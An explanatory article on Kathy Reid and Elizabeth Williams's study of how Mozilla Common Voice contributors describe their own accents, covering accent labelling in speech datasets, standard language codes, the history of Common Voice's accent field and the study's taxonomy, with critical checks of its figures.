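# How Common Voice contributors describe their own accents: the research of Kathy Reid and Elizabeth Williams

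## How speech datasets record accent

Mozilla Common Voice is an open collection of speech recorded by volunteers, who read sentences aloud in English or one of several hundred other languages and may add their age, gender and accent. In *Common Voice and Accent Choice* (2023), Kathy Reid and Elizabeth T. Williams, both of the School of Cybernetics at the Australian National University, studied how contributors describe their accents in their own words. They classed about two thirds of the descriptions as geographical. The rest covered things like the strength of the accent, the speaker's first language or the quality of the voice. They also found that some existing datasets don't label accent, and those that do label it mostly by country.

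The study has two versions. The February 2023 preprint covers version 11 of Common Voice's English recordings. The October 2023 paper, from the EAAMO conference on equity and access in algorithms, covers version 13 and adds Kiswahili. Reid gives the later version's abstract in *Common Voice and accent choice*, a post on Mozilla's forum.

Before her doctorate, Reid was director of developer relations at Mycroft.AI, an open source voice assistant startup. In ANU School of Cybernetics' *PhD Spotlight*, she recalls that the assistant often would not wake for her, which she attributes to its training by men with deeper voices and a specific accent. She told SLV LAB, a podcast of State Library Victoria, that one of her doctoral advisers worked on Common Voice and that she took a part-time job there as a voice data specialist, working on how the project represented speech data. By 2026 she was head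 of AI and machine learning at Mozilla Data Collective, which now distributes the Common Voice datasets. The preprint discloses a research partnership with the Mozilla Foundation, and scholarships paid for the doctorate.

### What an accent label is for

An accent is the way a person pronounces a language, including sounds, intonation and emphasis. A dialect is a form of a language that differs in vocabulary and grammar. Reid, an Australian, differs in accent from her American colleagues when she rhymes "vase" with "Mars" and they rhyme it with "ways". Calling a petrol station a "servo" is an example of dialect. Most Common Voice contributors read out sentences that somebody else wrote, so the recordings capture their accents but very little of their dialects.

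Reid and Williams define accent bias as the systemic difference in treatment that people experience because of their accent. This bias can occur without technology, and they cite research on jurors' judgments of guilt and on Black African-born nurses in the United States seeking management posts. They worry that speech recognition, the software that turns recorded speech into text, repeats the same unfairness automatically and for very many people at once.

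A speech dataset pairs audio clips with the text of what the speaker said, and may include a few facts about the speaker. During training, the recogniser predicts the text of a clip, and a program compares the prediction with the correct text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the next prediction closer. Reid told SLV LAB that in 2017 training a reasonably accurate recogniser took around 10,000 hours of speech, when Common Voice had about 500 hours of English. OpenAI trained the first version of its recogniser Whisper on about 680,000 hours. A model trained on thousands of hours of one accent and a few minutes of another will usually do better on the first.

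Developers check the result on recordings they kept out of training. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in the transcript divided by the number of words spoken. If a speaker says "the ferry leaves at nine" and the transcript reads "so the fairy leaves nine", one word is wrong, one is missing and one is added, so the rate is 3/5, or 60%.

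Suppose a speech recogniser is tested on 10,000 spoken words, 9,000 from speakers with accent A and 1,000 from speakers with accent B. It makes 540 errors on the first group and 150 on the second. The overall error rate is only 6.9%, but the rate is 6% for accent A and 15% for accent B, two and a half times as high. Researchers can calculate these separate rates only if the recordings have accent labels.

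Real gaps can be much larger. *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus* reports tests on EdAcc, a collection of almost 40 hours of video calls between friends who speak many kinds of English. In 2023 the best recogniser tested on it had an average word error rate of 19.7%, against 2.7% on clean readings in US English. But friends chatting are harder to transcribe than someone reading into a microphone, so accent doesn't explain the whole difference. Comparing groups of speakers within the corpus, which requires labels, gives better evidence. Every recogniser did worse on certain groups, including Jamaican and Nigerian speakers.

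### What twelve datasets record

To find out how common such labels are, Reid and Williams searched the web for open speech datasets and read the material that came with them. They also looked for datasets of synthetic speech but found none available. They contacted ten commercial suppliers, and three replied. None was comfortable being quoted directly, so the preprint combines their answers, reporting that suppliers label accent however the client asks, usually by country or by a region within a country. This commercial evidence is thin, but the preprint's table lets readers count how many of the twelve open datasets have such labels.

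| What the dataset records about accent | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Nothing | LibriSpeech, Multilingual LibriSpeech, TED-LIUM, People's Speech, Free ST American English Corpus |
| A country or region | Common Voice, VoxCeleb, Audio MNIST, English Accents in the British Isles |
| A detailed history of the speaker | AusTalk, Speech Accent Archive, Corpus of Regional African American Language |

LibriSpeech, in the first row, is a collection of audiobook recordings and one of the datasets researchers use most often to compare speech recognisers. The University of Edinburgh's *Introducing EdAcc* describes how steadily falling error rates on LibriSpeech and one other dataset led the press to report that machines had matched or beaten human transcribers. LibriSpeech has no accent labels, so a developer who relies on it alone cannot check which accents a recogniser transcribes well.

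The datasets in the second row differ a good deal in how much detail they give. VoxCeleb, which consists of speech from YouTube, has entries such as "USA", while Audio MNIST records the speaker's town. The histories in the last row are more detailed. AusTalk and the Speech Accent Archive give birthplace, native language and periods of immersion in a language, and the African American corpus gives city of residence, education and occupation. (The preprint's table credits the Archive to George Washington University, but its reference list has the correct institution, George Mason University.) Researchers can use these histories to group speakers in whatever way suits their question, which they can't do with only "USA".

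None of the twelve datasets uses a standard code for accent. The preprint does not estimate a percentage for the whole field, and twelve datasets from a web search would not support one. The later paper's abstract repeats, word for word, the preprint's conclusion that accent labels are "geographically, and predominantly, nationally bound".

The lack of a shared labelling scheme causes the most trouble when someone combines datasets. *AccentDB* (2020) has nine accents. Four are named after a first language, such as Telugu or Malayalam, one is "Indian", and the other four are American, Australian, British and Welsh. Someone merging it with a dataset that labels accents by country must decide whether to put Telugu under "Indian" and Welsh under "British", which would lose the detail that made the dataset useful. *Vox-Profile* (2025), a project that trained an accent classifier on several datasets,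 put all the speech from one of them under "Other".

Labels in speakers' own words also need sorting. For *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus* (2023), a trained linguist standardised speakers' descriptions, changing "Scottish (Fife)" to "Scottish English" and "American accent" to "US English". When speakers had answered "fluent", the linguist replaced it with a local label based on where they had lived and which languages they spoke. The corpus paper stresses that the results are "not definitive". *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers* (2025) still found the labels too irregular to use and grouped the second-language accents by hand into 35 categories.

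Finer labels make each group smaller. The same researchers downloaded a version of the Speech Accent Archive with 2,138 speakers and 200 accents, but only 68 of the accents had five or more examples of speech. An error rate calculated from four recordings is mostly noise, which is one reason broad labels persist. *PAREDA* (Jin, Srirag and Joshi, 2026), for example, presents a new dataset of conversations about research papers, in which the speakers have "Australian, Indian-English, and Chinese English accents".

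### What a standard code can express

BCP-47 is a standard for such labels, with rules for building short language codes. A code starts with the language, such as "en" for English, and can then add a region or a variant, so "en-AU" means Australian English. If every dataset used these codes, a program could pick out all the Australian English from a dozen datasets without a linguist reading the labels first.

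Reid and Williams see the attraction of the existing standards but hold that they erase diversity. Two speakers labelled en-AU may differ widely in formality, fluency or pitch, none of which the code records. The code fits people with more than one linguistic home especially badly. Someone who grew up in Adelaide and someone who learned English in Hanoi and moved to Melbourne at thirty might both be labelled en-AU, and a speech recogniser could easily do well on one and badly on the other.

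In the earlier example, suppose the 1,000 words under accent B came equally from two such groups, with 25 errors in one half and 125 in the other. The error rate for B is still 15%, but the rates for the two groups are 5% and 25%. A label that is too broad hides this gap just as having no label would, and is arguably worse, because the developer has checked for a gap and been reassured.

For a tutorial in January 2026, Reid prepared an "en-AU" selection from version 24 of Mozilla's Common Voice English. Mozilla Data Collective's *Common Voice v24 English* (2026) lists 55,673 clips under six accent labels. Two of them, "Australian English" and "General Australian", name only the country. Two name a state, South Australia and Queensland (as "Queenslandish"). Another places the speaker in Sydney, on the "middle eastern seaboard", and the sixth describes the accent as that of an educated Australian.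 The name "en-AU" does not distinguish between these labels. In the data file, the language code field reads only "en" on every row, and the accent is stored as ordinary text in a separate field.

The broad grouping can still be useful. Reid's 2026 tutorial, *Make Whisper speak Australian with Mozilla Data Collective speech datasets*, was about fine-tuning, which means training a finished recogniser a little further on speech closer to that of its intended users. Common Voice has about 700 speakers who say they have an Australian accent, and somebody who wants a home assistant to understand Australians better in general may well prefer all 700 to a handful of Queenslanders. The broad grouping is less helpful for finding out which Australians the assistant understands poorly.

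### What practitioners and researchers write down

People who use the data also need to be able to find the labels. In *Right the docs*, published later in 2023, Reid and Williams studied the websites, papers, catalogue entries and metadata files that document speech datasets. They interviewed 13 people who work with voice data and checked the documents of nine datasets against a list of 41 items, such as the licence and the recording conditions.

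Eight of the nine datasets documented the speakers' gender in some form. Two documented accent, Common Voice and a small collection of spoken digits. Only one gave nationality, only one gave age, and none gave the speakers' language background or education. Five used a standard code such as BCP-47 to identify the language of the recordings, but these codes did not specify the speakers' accents. This is consistent with the preprint's finding that no dataset used a standard code, because that finding concerns accent.

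The two studies disagree about VoxCeleb. The preprint says it has a country label, while *Right the docs* says it records neither accent nor nationality. The second study used a metadata file for the collection's second release, which may explain the difference. Nationality is a poor substitute for accent anyway, since many US citizens learned English in other countries.

The interviews show how these gaps affect daily work. One practitioner had used a popular dataset for some time before listening to it and noticing that every voice was North American, a fact stated in the accompanying paper. Another wondered whether to label the dialect of each recording, whether to let speakers label their own, and whether someone should then review the answers. A third complained that "there is no unified format". Thirteen people, eight of them in the United States or Australia, cannot represent a profession,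 and Reid and Williams planned a wider questionnaire to test the results.

Speech researchers do not agree on what the word "accent" covers. Del Rio and colleagues note that people in speech recognition sometimes use "accent" and "dialect" interchangeably. In *Everyone has an accent*, presented at the large speech technology conference Interspeech in 2023, Markl and Lai reviewed how the conference's papers had used the term from 2004 to 2022. They skimmed 319 papers that a search for "accent" returned, and about half of those were about a different sense of the word, emphasis within words and sentences. They then analysed more closely all 94 papers that came up for "accented".

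Sixty-six of those 94 papers concerned the way groups of people speak, and 37 dealt with second-language speakers. Most of the 66 described the accents to some degree, but 19 only named a variety or a dataset, and just 12 named the accent in the title. The other titles tended to refer to "foreign accents" or "accented speech", as though a finding about one group of learners would hold for the rest. In fifteen papers, listeners rated how strong a speaker's accent was, mostly on a scale that began at "no accent". One study sorted speakers into "native" (with the US, the UK and Australia as examples), "non-native", and several degrees of "Indian".

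Markl and Lai object that nobody speaks without an accent. When researchers write "unaccented", they usually mean the standard variety of some country, and a reader from elsewhere may not be able to tell which. Vague labels also make experiments hard to repeat, because "non-native speakers of English" could be almost anyone. Prinos, Patwari and Power (2024) took up the same problem in *Speaking of accent*, a content analysis of misconceptions about accent in speech recognition research.

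Markl and Lai's suggested remedies include using BCP-47 codes and describing the relevant sounds and the speakers' backgrounds. Their position is closer to Reid and Williams's than it may seem. The code en-AU is far too coarse to show which Australians a recogniser fails, but it is still more informative than "accented English".

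## Common Voice's move from a fixed list to self-description

Until the end of 2021, Common Voice contributors who wanted to give an accent had to pick it from a list. Anyone whose accent was missing could suggest it only through GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Volunteers in each language seem to have chosen the entries, and the lists followed no common plan. Markl and McNulty (2022) observed in *Language technology practitioners as language managers* that the Spanish list was divided by geographical area and the German one by country. The English list separated Scotland from England but had one broad entry for the United States, and it left out African American English. Most contributors to the English recordings left the accent field blank.

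### The 2019 proposal

In May 2019 the Mozilla staff behind Common Voice and the speech recogniser Deep Speech proposed asking the same question for every language: "Where does your accent comes from?" In *Feedback needed*, a thread on the project's forum, they suggested letting people choose a country, region or city. They hoped people would choose cities, because they thought exact locations were more useful for training. Non-native speakers could also answer "My native language".

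Contributors soon thought of people whom the question did not fit. One described native speakers of Arabic who had gone to British or American boarding schools and spoken only English for most of their youth. Listeners might take them for native English speakers, so it was unclear which box they should tick. The contributor also mentioned Germans in the Gulf who speak Persian with a thick Gulf Arabic accent, and British or American citizens raised abroad whose English sounds partly Spanish. The contributor wanted to ask everyone what had influenced their accent and let them list several languages and places.

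Other objections concerned the places. Basque accent regions do not match political ones, so two speakers with different accents might name the same nearest city. A contributor who had worked on the Taiwanese accent list compared it with the proposed list of world cities and estimated that the new list was about 20% accurate. A New Zealander pointed out that about half the world's people don't live in cities. A developer building a speech recogniser for someone with dysarthria, a disorder that impairs articulation, asked for an accent category for such speakers. Staff replied that a model would need at least 1,000 different voices, and were unsure whether people with dysarthria sound enough alike to share a model.

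Another contributor proposed letting people tag themselves. Most people in Kansas City, for example, could use the tag "midwestern", and some might add "urban" or "latino". Mozilla staff answered that they had no time to maintain a list of tags and look for duplicates in every language. Two years later, Common Voice adopted a very similar system and left the cleanup to the people who use the data.

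### The plan to ask where people had lived

Rubén Martín, who ran the consultation, announced the fifth version of the strategy (v5) on 25 March 2020 (Martín 2020, *Feedback needed*). The 2019 proposal had relied on people to judge where their accents came from. In v5, Mozilla concluded on the advice of phoneticians that self-identification "can't be reliable", because bias or lack of knowledge makes people poor judges of how they sound. The strategy cites three works on this point, one of them about Hong Kong students, but doesn't say how often people misname their own accents.

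Common Voice would therefore ask people where they had grown up, where else they had lived for more than five years, and for how long, instead of asking about their accents. Linguists would divide each language into a few large areas and use these histories to place speakers in them. Somebody who had spent their first 20 years in one place would probably belong to that area, unless they had since lived elsewhere for a long time. The question would be optional. If a contributor clicked anywhere in Texas, the system would store one generic point for the whole state. Mozilla would publish nothing about regions with fewer than 100 speakers.

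This plan suited Mozilla, which then wanted to use the dataset to train speech recognisers for the main markets where it had products. A company with customers in southern Spain needs to know which recordings sound like the speech there more than it needs to know what the speakers call their accents.

Mozilla does not seem to have carried out the plan. Its *Common Voice Quarter 1 2020 Community Update* (2020) describes finished and planned features but does not mention a question about location. Mozilla reorganised in August 2020, and Scowcroft's *Mozilla Org Wide Updates* told contributors that Common Voice would get no new features and have no permanent community manager while Mozilla considered where to house it. Early in 2021, Mozilla's *Update on Common Voice* named the Mozilla Foundation as the project's new home. Contributors were still using the old lists when work on the accent field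 resumed that year. Mozilla's announcements do not explain why it dropped the location question, but the freeze on new features is a likely cause.

Mozilla's change of course was easy to miss. In February 2022, Markl and McNulty wrote that Mozilla was replacing an apparent "null policy" on accents with a declared strategy, and linked to v5, but by then Mozilla had done nearly the opposite.

### Free text and variants

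Mozilla's *Weekly Update 26th July* (2021) announced work on the accent field because contributors had difficulties with it. In *Weekly Update 12th August*, Hillary invited contributors to sessions on 1 and 2 September to discuss two possible designs. The sessions were limited to English-language contributors on desktop computers, with more languages and smaller screens to follow.

In December 2021, Mozilla Foundation's *Languages and Common Voice* explained that contributors could now describe their accents in their own words and add as many as they liked, without going through GitHub. They could still pick an accent from the predetermined list. The form described an accent as the way you pronounce words, which can be shaped by where you have lived and which other languages you speak. Mozilla added, "You can share any information you feel is relevant here," which invited contributors to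 describe more than their pronunciation.

The preprint by Reid and Williams dates the free-text field to mid-2022, but December 2021 is better supported. The foundation's announcement supports the earlier date, as does a January 2022 remark by Francis Tyers, linguistic adviser to Common Voice, that accents "were becoming a rich freeform field". Mozilla may have extended the field to more languages or devices later, which would explain the preprint's date, but Mozilla's announcements don't confirm this. If the field did open in December, contributors to version 11 had about six months longer to type in their accents than the preprint implies.

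The foundation's announcement also introduced variants. A variant is a form of a language shared by a group of speakers, with its own vocabulary, grammar and norms. Some communities had felt marginalised when Common Voice filed their way of speaking under "accent". Others, especially those with large diasporas, had felt they might need to set up a new language, which would have split the recordings into smaller datasets. Mozilla avoided the word "dialect" because people have sometimes used it as a slight. It gave the example of Kiswahili, where speakers of Congolese Swahili and Chimwiini would not easily understand each other, yet the old form could record the difference only as one of accent.

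Variants brought back a fixed list. Each language community proposes its own variants, up to ten per language, and Mozilla labels them with BCP-47 codes where it can. In Mozilla's *Ask Me Anything (AMA) session on Common Voice Variants for Languages* (2022), Tyers explained that a French speaker of Mexican Spanish could give Mexican Spanish as the variant and French as the accent. He thought that broad categories might get lost among the typed accents, and that variants would preserve them. Mozilla's *Weekly Update Thread* dates the variant field to March 2022, and its *Weekly Update* lists the first languages to have it as Portuguese, Kiswahili and Welsh. For the time being, English speakers still had to put everything in the accent field.

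People who need broad categories of English can build them from the accent field, though some detail is lost. *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (2026) describes sorting Common Voice recordings into Indian, UK and US groups by searching the accent text. Any entry containing "england english" counts as UK. An entry containing "india" counts as Indian only if it mentions neither England English nor the United States. A contributor who listed both an Indian accent and England English would therefore end up in the UK group.

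### Can speakers name their own accents?

Common Voice volunteers check whether a recording matches its sentence, but Reid and Williams acknowledge that nobody checks the speaker's accent. The free-text field therefore depends on speakers being able to describe their own accents accurately, which people cannot do according to v5.

The most direct test comes from Cole and Strycharczuk, in *Evaluating the Role of Self-Description in Demarcating Accents*. They studied 186 people aged 18 to 33 who had spent at least half their years between ages three and 18 in Southeast England. In earlier work they had measured how the speakers pronounced diphthongs, vowels that glide from one sound to another, as in "mouth" and "price". A statistical method then sorted the speakers by these vowels alone and found three clusters. The clusters matched accents that linguists had already described:

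- Multicultural London English (49 speakers), a newer accent that other languages have influenced and that is common among young Londoners from ethnic minorities
- Standard Southern British English (89 speakers), the modern descendant of the upper-class accent known as Received Pronunciation
- Estuary English (48 speakers), which linguists often place between Received Pronunciation and Cockney

The speakers rated from 0 to 100 how well six labels described their accents: "London", "Queen's English", "Cockney", "Estuary", "Southeast" and "typical of where they live". Cole and Strycharczuk trained a statistical model to predict each person's cluster from these ratings. They used three quarters of the speakers for training and the rest for testing, and repeated this 1,000 times with different splits. For comparison, they trained other models on the vowel measurements and on demographic facts.

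| What the model used | Speakers placed in the right cluster |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always guessing the largest cluster) | 48% |
| Ethnicity, gender, age, class, boarding school, and London or elsewhere | 54% |
| Speakers' ratings of the six labels | 64% |
| Vowel measurements | 86% |

The first row is not in the paper but follows from the cluster sizes, since 89 of the 186 speakers belonged to the largest cluster. For the ratings, the paper's abstract gives 62%, but its results section gives 64%. Even the vowel measurements could not place everyone, because the accents shade into one another. Speakers' ratings improved on blind guessing by rather less than half as much as the vowel measurements did. Cole and Strycharczuk conclude that self-description is "a relatively poor predictor of accent", which is fair, but the ratings did carry some information about sound. On average, speakers of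 Multicultural London English gave "London" 72 points, compared with 49 in the Estuary cluster and 39 in the Standard Southern one.

The speakers also described their accents in their own words, which is closer to what Common Voice asks. "London" was the most frequent word in all three clusters. "Posh" appeared 13 times in the Standard Southern cluster and "common" five times in the Estuary cluster, but most people used neither. Cole and Strycharczuk did not calculate how well these descriptions predicted the clusters, so the 64% figure applies only to the ratings.

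The results support Mozilla's doubts about self-identification, but they also cast some doubt on its alternative, because the demographic facts, including location, did worse than the speakers' own ratings. This was a weak test of v5, since the model's only location data was whether someone's county was London, while v5 would have collected a history of places. The task was also unusually hard because it involved telling apart three overlapping accents within one corner of England. People may well name their accents more reliably when the differences are as broad as those between Scottish and Australian accents.

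### Labels that match the sound and labels that don't

In the Mozilla forum thread *Thoughts on accents*, a contributor suggested having everyone read the same sentence from time to time and using software to group them by sound, without relying on their labels. In *AccentFold*, Owodunni, Yadavalli and colleagues (2024) did something similar with African accents of English, but also used the speakers' labels. They used recordings from AfriSpeech-200, a dataset with 2,463 speakers from 13 countries and 120 self-reported accents, to train a model to transcribe speech and name the accent at the same time. The model turns each recording into a long list of numbers, and recordings with similar numbers appear close together when plotted.

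Many labels fitted the map well. Nigerian accents lay nearer to Ghanaian accents than to Kenyan or South African ones. People who reported both Igbo and Yoruba accents fell between the Igbo and Yoruba groups, which is encouraging for Common Voice's decision to let people name several accents. Distances on the map also helped the researchers find different names for the same accent, such as "luo" and "dholuo".

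Other labels matched the recordings poorly. Eleven speakers in Nigeria described their accent as "English", but all their recordings fell among those of speakers from the country's southeast. Two speakers who reported "South African English" were closest to Afrikaans speakers, and a group in South Africa who called their accent Portuguese were close to speakers of Zulu and Tswana.

This comparison is weaker than Cole and Strycharczuk's because the model was trained partly on the same self-reported labels that the map seemed to confirm, so some of the agreement is built in. Several of the mismatched groups are also tiny. But the map does capture something useful about sound. When Owodunni and colleagues used it to choose training recordings for accents new to the recogniser, the word error rate fell by a relative 4.6% compared with other ways of choosing.

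Owodunni and colleagues treat the odd labels as noise and look for "possible true accent labels" behind them. That makes sense if labels are meant to predict pronunciation, so that a reader of "Estuary English" can guess how the speaker will say "mouth". But a label can also record identity, meaning the group speakers feel they belong to or how they think others hear them. The South Africans who wrote "Portuguese" may have been describing their families or first language. An Estuary speaker who writes "common" is commenting on social class, and measuring their vowels could not disprove that comment.

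People who use the data may need either kind of label. A developer who wants more recordings of a particular vowel needs labels that predict sound, which "London" does poorly. Someone studying whether a speech recogniser works badly for Nigerians has good reason to want to know who calls their accent Nigerian, even if those speakers' vowels do not cluster neatly. The v5 strategy suited the developer's purpose, while the free-text field gives more weight to how speakers see themselves.

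*The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus* criticises Common Voice's self-reported accents as imprecise, but the Edinburgh researchers asked speakers in EdAcc, their collection of video calls, to describe their own accents too. They also asked which languages each speaker had learned before age five and which later, when the speaker had started learning English, which languages they used with friends, family and colleagues, and where they had lived for more than three years. They published the answers with the recordings and left the accent descriptions as the speakers had written them. Each speaker also read the same short passage aloud, so a linguist can compare pronunciation directly.

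The Edinburgh researchers checked their labels with software trained to tell 107 languages apart. Unlike the model behind AccentFold, it had not been trained on the labels it was used to check. On a map of the six most common accents, speakers with the same label tended to appear close together, and Kenyan and Nigerian English were next to each other. This is good evidence that self-descriptions can reflect how people sound, at least for broad groups and after a linguist has standardised the wording. The researchers still deny that each speaker has one "true" label, because many had lived in several countries.

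EdAcc has both kinds of answer, so a user can see that someone calls their accent American, grew up speaking Vietnamese and has lived in Scotland, and can decide which fact matters. EdAcc paid its speakers £10 for every 15 minutes of conversation. Common Voice would find it harder to ask for this much information because it relies on volunteers, most of whom had skipped even the one accent question in the English version.

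## What contributors wrote about their accents

In version 11 of Common Voice's English recordings, released in September 2022, 14,822 contributors had given an accent. An accent entry is everything one contributor gave in the accent field, whether a choice from the list, typed words or both. Reid and Williams reduced these entries to 164 distinct accents, 16 predetermined and 148 self-described. They then sorted the accents by the kind of information each carried.

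### From entries to accents

Reid and Williams started from the file of validated recordings, which volunteers had checked against the sentences being read. The file had about 1.6 million rows, one for each clip. They kept one row per speaker and dropped speakers who had given no accent.

The preprint gives the number of unique speakers at this stage as 861,134, which can't be right. Common Voice (2022) listed only 84,673 users for the whole English release, and Common Voice (2026) lists 99,724 for the much larger release of March 2026. MFA's *Source*, which describes version 17 for users of a program that aligns speech with text, lists 1,625,987 recordings by 71,160 speakers.

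The figure 861,134 is probably the number of clips whose speakers gave an accent. That would be 53% of the validated clips, close to the share in the March 2026 release, which is at most 58%. The mistake affects the response rate but not the taxonomy, which is based on the 14,822 entries. About 17.5% of the 84,673 users gave an accent, while the preprint's figure would give a rate of less than 2%.

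Next, Reid and Williams had to separate the accents within each entry. Common Voice puts a comma between accents, but some accent names also contain commas. Splitting the text at every comma would break the predetermined accent "India and South Asia (India, Pakistan, Sri Lanka)" into three pieces. Reid and Williams wrote text-matching rules to handle these cases.

Reid and Williams also merged different wordings of the same accent, such as the ten or so ways contributors had written "Midwestern United States". But they kept "London" and "East London" apart, preserving more local detail than the linguist who tidied the labels for *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus*. That linguist could consult speaker histories, while Reid and Williams had only what contributors had typed or picked.

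Some answers combined several kinds of information. One contributor wrote "Indian with a tinge of an RP accent", where RP stands for Received Pronunciation. Reid and Williams split this into three parts:

- "Indian", a place
- "Received Pronunciation", a named accent that also marks a register, or style of speech suited to a social situation
- "tinge", the strength of the accent

Each part counts as one of the 164 accents, even "tinge", which isn't an accent on its own. Splitting answers this way makes it possible to count every mention of India or of accent strength, but it loses how the parts relate to each other. This contributor had a tinge of RP, but an RP accent with a tinge of Indian would be split into the same three parts.

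A few contributors answered in other languages, and Reid and Williams translated these answers into English with Google Translate. One answer became "pronounced Ukrainian accent", which they split into "pronounced" and "Ukrainian". They describe the original as Ukrainian in the preprint, but the spelling is Russian. The translation is correct either way, but the difference matters to anyone interested in the speaker's languages.

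Finally, Reid and Williams gave each accent at least one accent descriptor, a label for the kind of information it gives, such as a country or a first language. "Kiwi" got two, because it is a popular name for an accent and also refers to a country. Seven accents had more than one descriptor, which brought the total to 171. Reid and Williams don't report having a second person sort the accents independently, so it is hard to know how far another researcher would have agreed. They published their code, so anyone who prefers different rules can change them and rerun the analysis.

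### Links between accents

When a contributor named several accents, Reid and Williams recorded a link, or co-reference, between each pair. For example, an entry listing "England English", "Northern England" and "Northumbrian English" would produce three links. An entry with *n* accents produces *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, so five accents produce ten.

The 164 accents had 297 links between them, out of 13,366 possible pairs. The number of links rises quickly with the length of an entry, so a few contributors who wrote long entries could account for many of the 297.

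Reid and Williams drew the result as a force-directed graph, in which each point is an accent and each line is a co-reference, joining two accents that a contributor named together. Software normally arranges such a graph by pulling linked points together and pushing the others apart. But they moved the points by hand, because grouping them by descriptor had made the links hard to see. Accents that sit close together are therefore not necessarily similar or named by the same contributor.

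The links are useful because they often join a broad label to a narrower one. If a contributor gives both "United States English" and "Midwestern United States", people looking for American speech or for Midwestern speech can find that contributor.

### What the accents describe

This is the preprint's taxonomy for version 11:

| Kind of information | Descriptors | Of these, predetermined | Example |
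|---|---|---|---|
| Region within a country | 44 | 0 | Midwestern United States |
| Country | 42 | 12 | Kiwi |
| Region covering several countries | 15 | 4 | European |
| City | 10 | 0 | New York |
| Other geographic | 1 | 0 | none given |
| First or other language | 13 | 0 | non-native speaker |
| Register | 12 | 0 | academic |
| Strength of accent | 10 | 0 | mild |
| Voice quality | 7 | 0 | sultry |
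| Named accent | 6 | 0 | Okie |
| Phonetic detail | 5 | 0 | cot-caught merger |
| Mixed or variable accent | 4 | 0 | International English |
| Uncertainty | 1 | 0 | none given |
| Physical change | 1 | 0 | none given |
| **Total** | **171** | **16** | |

The first five rows total 112 geographic descriptors. The preprint gives this as 68.29%, which is 112 divided by the 164 accents. Dividing by the 171 descriptors gives 65.5%, so "around two-thirds" holds either way. The preprint also gives 0.61% for the ten descriptors of accent strength, but ten divided by 164 is 6.1%. This is evidently a slip, since 0.61% is the correct figure for the categories with a single descriptor.

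All 16 accents on the predetermined list are geographic, which raises the geographic share. Of the 155 descriptors that contributors supplied in their own words, 96 are geographic, or 62%. The order of the categories also changes, with 44 regions within countries and only 30 countries. This suggests that many people typed their own description because the national label on the list was too broad for them.

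The table counts distinct descriptions, not speakers. "Midwestern United States" came from 17 people and "sultry" from one, but each counts once in its row. Two thirds of the descriptions are geographic, but the share of contributors who described their accents geographically must be much higher, because most people picked from the list.

The non-geographic descriptors are varied, but they come from a very small group of people. Reid and Williams give the number of speakers for 18 of the 59 descriptors, and these add up to 39 mentions. If the rest were equally common, there would be about 130 mentions in all, or less than 1% of the 14,822 entries. The real number may be lower, because Reid and Williams probably quoted the more frequent descriptors.

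That group is also self-selected. Reid and Williams point out that contributors are likely to have free time, technical ability and a suitable device. In version 11, men had recorded 45% of the English clips and women 15%, and most of the rest came from people who gave no gender. Two people typed "London" and one typed "New York", but these counts don't show how common those accents are worldwide. Different volunteers could also add new categories.

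### Places, languages and "European"

The regional descriptions mostly match areas known for a distinct accent, such as the American Midwest and the American South, which six people named. One person wrote "Sydney", although Reid and Williams understand that the city has no accent of its own within Australian English. The speaker may hear a difference that they don't, or may just have given a home town.

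It is often unclear whether an answer refers to a place. "German", "French" and "Polish" can each refer to a language or a nationality, so someone who writes "Polish" may mean that Polish is their first language. Reid and Williams consider this reading but doubt it, because people also used broad labels such as "European", which isn't a language.

Their doubt seems too strong, since different contributors may have meant different things. How the labels are classified also affects the main result. If all 30 self-described country labels referred to a language, the geographic share would fall from 65.5% to 48%. That is an extreme case, since the labels include "Kiwi", which is not a language, but reclassifying even some of them would make first language a much larger category.

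Six people described their accent as "European", six as "Slavic" and five as "Eastern European". This surprised Reid and Williams, who had expected these contributors to name a country or a smaller region as well. A few did, linking "European" to Dutch and German, "Slavic" to Russian and "Eastern European" to Polish, but most of the expected links were missing. Reid and Williams speculate that people from regions with a complicated history and current conflicts may not want to identify with one nation.

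That could be true of some of them, but 17 mentions are too few to establish it, and there are simpler explanations. Listeners who couldn't be more specific may have told some contributors they sound Eastern European. Others may have thought one answer was enough, or preferred not to reveal their nationality in a public dataset. "Slavic" is also a language family, so a speaker of Czech or Serbian could choose it to describe the influence of their first language without thinking about national identity.

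Reid and Williams also place "Wolof", "Cantonese" and "Hmong", each given by one speaker, in their supranational category, which is for regions covering several countries. They treat these as weak evidence that people identify with something broader than a nation. But all three are languages, and would fit at least as well in the category for first or other language. Moving them would reduce the number of self-described accents in the supranational category from 11 to eight.

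Reid and Williams suggest in their preprint that contributors might like standard codes for labels such as "European". They imagine a code for the English of Europe, similar to es-419, which represents Latin American Spanish in BCP-47, the standard behind codes like en-AU. BCP-47's region numbers already include 150 for Europe and 151 for Eastern Europe, so en-150 and en-151 are valid codes. "Slavic" is harder to encode because it isn't a region.

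The form may have encouraged geographic answers. Contributors could see the predetermined list, and Reid and Williams acknowledge that it probably influenced what they typed. To measure the effect, Mozilla would have to show the list to one random group of contributors and hide it from another, which was beyond the scope of the study.

The explanation beside the field may also have influenced what contributors wrote, since Common Voice mentioned places and other languages in it. Places are the largest group in the taxonomy, and first or other language is the largest category outside that group. But people may think of places first however the form is worded. In another study, young people in Southeast England who described their accents in their own words also favoured geographical terms, such as "British" or "London".

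### "Non-native", "mild" and "sultry"

Eight people called themselves non-native speakers and five said English was their second language. Reid and Williams take this as a sign that "native speaker" is an unmarked category, the linguists' term for a default that people leave unsaid. Someone who learned English at school in Warsaw may feel they should say so, while someone who grew up speaking it in Ohio is unlikely to type "native speaker".

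This makes the label hard to use as data. Thirteen mentions among 14,822 entries clearly don't cover all the second-language speakers, so a researcher can't assume everyone else is a native speaker. The category also includes answers about fluency, such as "Mid-level". Reid and Williams suggest giving fluency its own category in future, since a person can speak a second language fluently and still have a strong accent in it.

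People who mentioned the strength of their accent usually played it down. Three wrote "little bit", one "mild" and one "tinge". The two exceptions were a speaker with a "heavy" Cantonese accent and the one with the pronounced Ukrainian accent. The modest answers may be accurate, or the speakers may have been polite or hopeful. The entries alone can't show which is true, because Common Voice doesn't check accent labels and "mild" has no fixed meaning across speakers.

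Some answers described social style, including "academic" (three people), "educated" (two) and "formal" (one). Others, such as "sultry" and "sassy", described the voice. Contributors had been invited on the form to share anything they thought relevant, although these answers may seem useless for speech recognition and some may be jokes.

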